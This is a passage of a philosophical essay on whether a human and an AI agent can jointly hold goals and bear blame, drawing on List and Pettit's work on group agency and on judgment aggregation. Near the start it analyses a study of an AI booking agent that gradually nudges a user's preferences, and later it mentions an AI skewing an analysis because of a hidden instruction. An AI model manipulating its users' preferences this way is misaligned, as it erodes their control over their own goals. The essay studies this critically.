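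Such a small nudge can matter because random influences mostly cancel out, while repeated nudges in the same direction add up. Over 10,000 steps, random pushes of size 1 typically move a value by about √10,000, or 100. Pushes of 1/200 that always go the same way move it by 50. The AI's nudges also favour whichever option is already ahead, which widens its lead.

The simulation is weaker support for another of their claims, that AI systems designed to serve human intent will tend to reduce people's control over their lives. Mitelut and colleagues built the nudge into the program themselves and included nothing to counteract it, whereas real people get bored, talk to friends and notice that they are spending too much. The trial of analysts didn't test whether an agent's influence lasts.

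The more modest point seems right. If the agent helped to produce a preference, satisfying that preference is poor evidence that the agent served its user. Suppose that in January the woman asks for cheap flights. The agent often chooses the earliest of several equally cheap flights, and by December she asks for early flights and no longer mentions the price. The agent has done what she asked in both months. She may have tried early flights and learned that she likes quiet airports, or the agent may have stopped showing her anything else.

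Influence alone doesn't make the December goal less hers, because people also get their goals from parents, friends and advertisements. It matters more whether she would keep the preference after seeing what she had been missing. She could find out by spending a month with an agent that favors later flights. If she goes back to early flights afterwards, we have good reason to call the preference her own.

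Mitelut and colleagues propose a different remedy. Their AI would add the approval it expects from the human for each action to a measure of how many worthwhile goals the action leaves open to her, then choose the action with the highest total. The measure can give extra weight to any goal she loses. In the simulation, a simple limit on how far the AI could shift the value of an option kept the human's choices more varied. But outside a simulation, somebody has to judge which goals are worthwhile, and they think AI systems will increasingly have to do this because people can't foresee the effects of complicated actions. To keep the woman from drifting into a taste for early flights, her agent would then decide which of her possible tastes to protect.

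## Can the human and the AI together be an agent with a goal of its own?

A goal might belong to the woman and her booking agent as a pair, rather than to either of them alone or to the company that built the agent. People already talk about organisations this way, as when they say a firm wants to enter the Brazilian market. A *group agent* is a collective with beliefs and goals of its own, and philosophers disagree about which collectives qualify.

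### What a group needs to be an agent

The best-known account of group agency is by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) builds on it and gives three conditions for being an agent, which closely match those Köhler applies to machines. An agent has states that represent how things are, states that motivate it by specifying how things should be, and the capacity to act on both. A firm can meet these conditions if it tracks its sales, sets targets and cuts its prices when sales fall short.

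List points out that economists explain what firms do by treating the firm itself as a rational agent, much as some theories of international relations treat states. This is his reply to the view that a firm's goals are just shorthand for its managers' goals. If our best explanations must refer to a group's goals, we have a provisional reason to think those goals are real. Pedestrians on a street fail this test because attributing a group goal to them explains nothing. Striking workers also fail it, even though they act together, because what each worker wants is enough to explain the strike. So a human and an AI could collaborate closely without forming a group agent.

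List is also stricter than Dennett. On Dennett's view, a system has goals if we can reliably predict its behavior by attributing goals to it, but List treats successful prediction only as good evidence that the system has the required states. A ranking that predicts a team's bookings would then be evidence that the team has a goal, but not proof.

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, looks at how a group deals with conflicts among its judgments. List, in *Group knowledge and group rationality*, gives an example with three experts who are writing a report on air pollution. One thinks that particle levels are above a certain limit and that such levels cause disease, so she concludes that residents are at risk. Another agrees only about the levels and the third only about the disease, so both reject the conclusion. If they decide each point by majority vote, the group accepts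 both premises but rejects the conclusion, and its report contradicts itself.

Pettit argues that any group with declared purposes, unlike a crowd that happens to be in the same square, will run into this problem and has to solve it by being rational as a group, even if its members are already rational as individuals. For example, the experts could vote only on the premises and accept the conclusion that follows, even though most of them disagree with it.

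Changing the voting system doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure guarantees a group complete and consistent judgments if it accepts any consistent views from members, gives members equal weight, and decides every question in the same way, using only their views on that question. A group therefore has to give up at least one of these properties, and a group that divides questions among specialists gives up equal weight.

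List adds that we can regard group agents as a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on social instead of electronic hardware. If an agent can consist of neurons, circuits or people, it can presumably also consist of people and circuits together. That makes a human-AI agent possible in principle, but whether a particular team is one depends on how it works.

### A project that neither member wants

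Suppose a company asks a product manager and an AI model whether to develop a solar-powered kettle. It wants to go ahead if customers want the kettle and the company's engineers can build it. The manager decides whether customers want it, and the AI decides whether the engineers can build it. Each also has a private opinion on the other's question.

| | Do customers want it? | Can we build it? | Should we go ahead? |
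|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | No | No |
| AI | No | Yes | No |
| Team | Yes (the manager's answer) | Yes (the AI's answer) | Yes |

The team goes ahead with a project that both members would reject. List calls this way of deciding a "distributed premise-based procedure". The team's decision conflicts with its members' views more than in the pollution example, where one expert agreed with the conclusion.

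The decision isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose the manager puts the chance of demand at 80% and the chance that the kettle is feasible at 30%, while the AI puts them at 30% and 80%. If the two questions are independent, the manager and the AI each give the project a 24% chance of success (0.8 × 0.3). Combining the manager's estimate of demand with the AI's estimate of feasibility gives 64% (0.8 × 0.8). If the manager knows customers and the AI knows engineering, 64% is the better estimate, because each 24% combines an expert's judgment with an amateur's. But if the manager has watched two earlier solar products fail in the workshop, the procedure discards evidence about feasibility that the team needed.

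The two members might add a rule that the team never does what both oppose. The team would then hold that customers want the kettle, that the engineers can build it, and that the company shouldn't go ahead, which contradicts its own standard. *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* sets out when a group can decide by premises and still respect unanimous views on the conclusion, and when combining the two leaves one member or a small set in control. In the kettle team, the conflict remains possible as long as each member settles one question alone. The company could avoid it by letting the manager answer both questions, or by requiring both members to agree before the team says yes to either. Both remedies give up some of the benefit of having specialists.

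The case shows that we can't always work out a team's decision from what its members want the team to do. Suppose the team next considers a solar-powered toaster, which both members think nobody wants and nobody can build. Both oppose the toaster, just as both opposed the kettle, but this time the team rejects the project. We can still work out each decision from the team's procedure and the members' answers about whether people want the product and whether it can be built.

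List takes such results as support for the view that group agency is more than the agency of the members. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, rejects that inference. A sceptic could point out that somebody at the company chose to divide the questions and to act on the answers, so a human decision explains why the team overrode its members. That seems a good explanation of the kettle case, because a team of two following a rule that someone else wrote can produce a surprising result without having a mind of its own.

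The decision would also have to last to count as a goal. Suppose that a week later the team must decide whether to hire an engineer for the kettle. If each member consults only their own opinion, the manager will oppose hiring because they think the kettle can't be built, and the AI will oppose it because it predicts that nobody will buy one. The team then drops the project, and its earlier decision has no effect on what it does later.

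Alternatively, the team might treat the decision about the kettle as settled. It hires the engineer because the project needs one, and finds another supplier when the first goes bankrupt. The team now keeps its later judgments consistent with its earlier ones, against the opinions of both members. This is much closer to having a goal, and we could see it only by watching a series of decisions.

### One booking and a standing workflow

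We can apply List's conditions to both the flight to Chicago and a more permanent arrangement. Suppose a consulting firm has a travel desk where a manager and an AI planner book 2,000 trips a year. The desk's aim, written in a shared file, is to get staff to client meetings on time at a reasonable cost. Every Friday the manager and the planner compare the week's trips with that aim and change their booking rules if necessary. Over time, they have settled on flights that arrive the evening before a meeting.

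| Condition | The flight to Chicago | The travel desk |
|---|---|---|
| Represents how things are | The woman knows about the meeting, and the agent has the fares | A shared record of delays, costs and missed meetings |
| Specifies how things should be | The woman's request and the agent's lean | A shared aim and the rules developed from it |
| Acts on both | The agent buys a ticket | The desk books trips, checks the results and corrects its rules |

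Together, the woman and her agent meet all the conditions, but we can explain the booking by her request and the agent's leaning, and a goal belonging to the pair would add nothing to that explanation. If the airline cancels the flight, either she or the agent looks for another, and we can again explain this by what one of them is trying to do.

Now suppose the travel manager leaves. The new manager thinks hotel nights are a waste of money but continues the Friday reviews. Then the firm replaces the planner with another company's model, which tends to book early morning flights. For two weeks, more people fly on the day of the meeting, and several arrive late. The late arrivals show up in the next review, and the desk goes back to booking flights that arrive the evening before.

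We would have expected that from the desk's goal, but not from the new manager's taste or the new model's leanings. However, an outcome can also stay the same after both swaps because there was no alternative, for instance if the only flight lands in the evening. To tell the two explanations apart, we could put an obstacle in the way. If the evening flights sell out and the desk tries trains, or asks the client for an afternoon meeting, it is looking for other ways to reach the same goal.

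Even so, the goal may not belong to the manager and the planner as a team. The firm wants its consultants to be punctual, and the travel desk may only be the part of the firm that arranges this. The desk would have a better claim to its own goal if it kept pursuing evening arrivals after the firm had stopped caring about them, as departments sometimes do. Much also depends on who can edit the shared file. If a director can change the aim with one sentence and the whole desk follows, the stated objective still determines what the desk does, and the aim looks more like the director's.

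### Functional hybrid collective agents

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophies*, argues that humans and AI systems can form a "functional hybrid collective agent" if they share the goals that guide their joint work (*goal alignment*), each contribute abilities that the other lacks (*functional complementarity*), and keep working together reliably by adjusting to each other (*stable interactivity*).

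The AI doesn't have to be conscious for the two to form a larger agent. In the article's example of tumour detection, a radiologist learns how to read the AI's confidence levels and what errors it tends to make, while feedback refines the AI's processing. Unlike a cell in a body, the human remains an agent within the larger one and can still adjust the AI and steer the system's goals.

The article requires a component to be inseparable from the way the system processes information, and indispensable to it. This answers a critic who might object that any tool use would count, so that if a scholar relied heavily on Google and Wikipedia to write a paper, her mind would absurdly include Google's servers. The processes of the human and the AI have to merge through continuous feedback in both directions, so working side by side and producing good results isn't enough. A notebook fails this test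 because it only stores what someone writes in it, whereas an AI and its user can change each other.

This answer rules out notebooks, but it is less clear which teams it includes. The scholar may be unable to do her work without a search engine, and many search engines adapt to their users. The travel desk raises the opposite problem. Its aim survived changes of manager and model, which was our best evidence that the desk had a goal, but which also shows that neither was inseparable from the system. We could say that the desk needs *some* planner, if not this particular one, but then the scholar also needs some search engine, and the first problem remains. The article concedes that measuring the required kind of integration is a big challenge. It also uses medicine as an example of both successful integration and its absence, arguing for the latter that a diagnostic AI can't understand a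 patient's emotions or ethical dilemmas.

Another objection is that AI lacks practical reason, the human capacity to act on values and experience. Critics argue that a judge can weigh a defendant's remorse while an AI can only process signs of it, and conclude that the AI must remain a tool. The article answers that judges also rely on inference and rules of thumb, and that members of a collective agent must respond reliably to each other but don't need to share experiences. This reply is more convincing, at least for goals. List's conditions don't mention experience either, and a firm can pursue profit without having experiences of its own. The objection matters more for blame, which requires some understanding of right and wrong.

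A bigger problem is that the theory requires goal alignment. If the human and the AI must already share their goals, the theory leaves out the cases where we most need to know whose goal the team is pursuing, such as when the planner leans towards something the human wouldn't choose. And if the AI is aligned and the human keeps control of the system's goals, it would be natural to say that the AI is pursuing the human's goal. The theory may describe a very good working relationship, but it gives little reason to think the pair has a goal of its own. List and Pettit's account is more useful because it allows a group to hold a view that none of its members shares.

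### Can a mixed group be to blame?

A group can have goals without being responsible for what it does. According to List, an agent is responsible only if it can make moral judgments and respond to them, has the information it needs, and controls its choices. A well-run company can meet these requirements, for example through an ethics committee that can stop a project.

Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, asks what happens when AI agents take over some of the jobs in a company. The paper starts from Britain's infected blood scandal, in which the National Health Service gave contaminated blood products to thousands of patients. Many people made mistakes, but each person's share of the blame might be very small, and perhaps only the state as a whole was fully culpable. Storrs-Fox thinks the same could be true of a group that includes AI agents.

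Many philosophers think that current AI systems, like dogs, have no understanding of morality. A mixed group can still have that understanding through its human members. But Storrs-Fox argues that the group is culpable for an action only if it could apply that understanding to the action, which requires humans to play an appropriate role in bringing the action about. Suppose the solar kettle can scald children, and the company leaves safety to the AI as part of judging whether its engineers can build the kettle. If no human is in a position to consider the danger, the team may not be culpable for selling the kettle, however bad the result. It could be culpable if a human had to approve the safety tests.

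This could give companies a reason to keep humans away from the worst decisions. Storrs-Fox wants regulators and corporate leaders to make sure humans are in the right places. List similarly proposes that regulators allow powerful organisations and autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if someone, or the system itself, is fit to answer for what they do.

Storrs-Fox argues that we may not be able to blame the human members of a mixed group collectively, in place of the mixed group, because they may not form a group of their own. The left-handed employees of a company don't have goals together or act together apart from their right-handed colleagues, and replacing those colleagues with AI agents wouldn't change that. This is a good argument about a company with hundreds of human staff, but it doesn't apply to a team of one human and one AI, because the human is already an agent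 we can hold responsible.

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that a group of humans and robots can't be morally responsible as a group. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele's view that an agent's autonomy depends partly on its history. If someone secretly implanted new values in a man overnight, we would hesitate to blame him for acting on them the next day. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that robots, as products of engineering, have the wrong kind of history for moral agency, even if they have every ability it requires. They also argue that a robot that isn't a moral agent can't carry part of the group's blame.

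The argument from history may also rule out groups that we do hold responsible. Collins and de Haan (2023), in *Group Responsibility and Historicism*, describe responsible organisations that are a problem for existing theories of this kind. The problem could arise because founders also design a company and write its purpose into its charter, yet we still blame the company. Hakli and Mäkelä could answer that a company has human members who can question the charter and change it. But a mixed group has human members too, so that answer would bring them closer to Storrs-Fox's view.

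*AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, a later paper by Hakli and Mäkelä with Telakivi and Kokkonen, considers a person who uses AI as an extension of her own mind. According to the paper, the AI may broaden what she can do as a moral agent, or undermine her autonomy and so reduce her responsibility. This approach suits small teams better because it lets us ask how far the AI helped or hindered the human without first deciding whether the pair is an agent. For instance, an analyst whose AI chose a skewed measure because of a hidden instruction seems less responsible for that choice than one who asked for the measure.

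### What the team's goal is good for

Attributing a goal to a team can help us predict and repair the team. A director who wants the travel desk to save on hotels has to change the aim or the Friday review. Hiring a thriftier manager won't work, because the review will lead the desk back to evening arrivals. In the kettle team, replacing either member might accomplish little, but asking both members both questions would at least reveal their doubts.

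It is less clear that we should move blame to the team. *Human–algorithm hybrids as (quasi-)organizations?* argues that the actions of people and algorithms are sometimes so intertwined that we can no longer hold individuals accountable and need collective accountability instead. But two contributions can be hard to separate even when both are large, and a company could deliberately make them hard to separate by keeping poor records.

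On List's account, individuals are still responsible for carrying out or authorising a group's decisions, and for designing the way the group makes them. List applies the same standard to people who operate, approve or build AI systems, so nobody should escape the consequences of a harmful act by saying that "the algorithm did it". In the kettle case, the person who divided the questions could have foreseen that the team would ignore each member's doubts, and so may deserve more blame than the manager or anyone who maintains the AI.

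Holding the group responsible is meant to cover what remains after that. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people, an inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List notes that holding the company itself responsible might have closed the gap, for instance through penalties on its assets or its permission to operate. A woman and her AI booking agent have no joint assets or licence, so if a court fined them for a fraudulent expense claim, the money would have to come from her, her employer or the company that sold her the agent.
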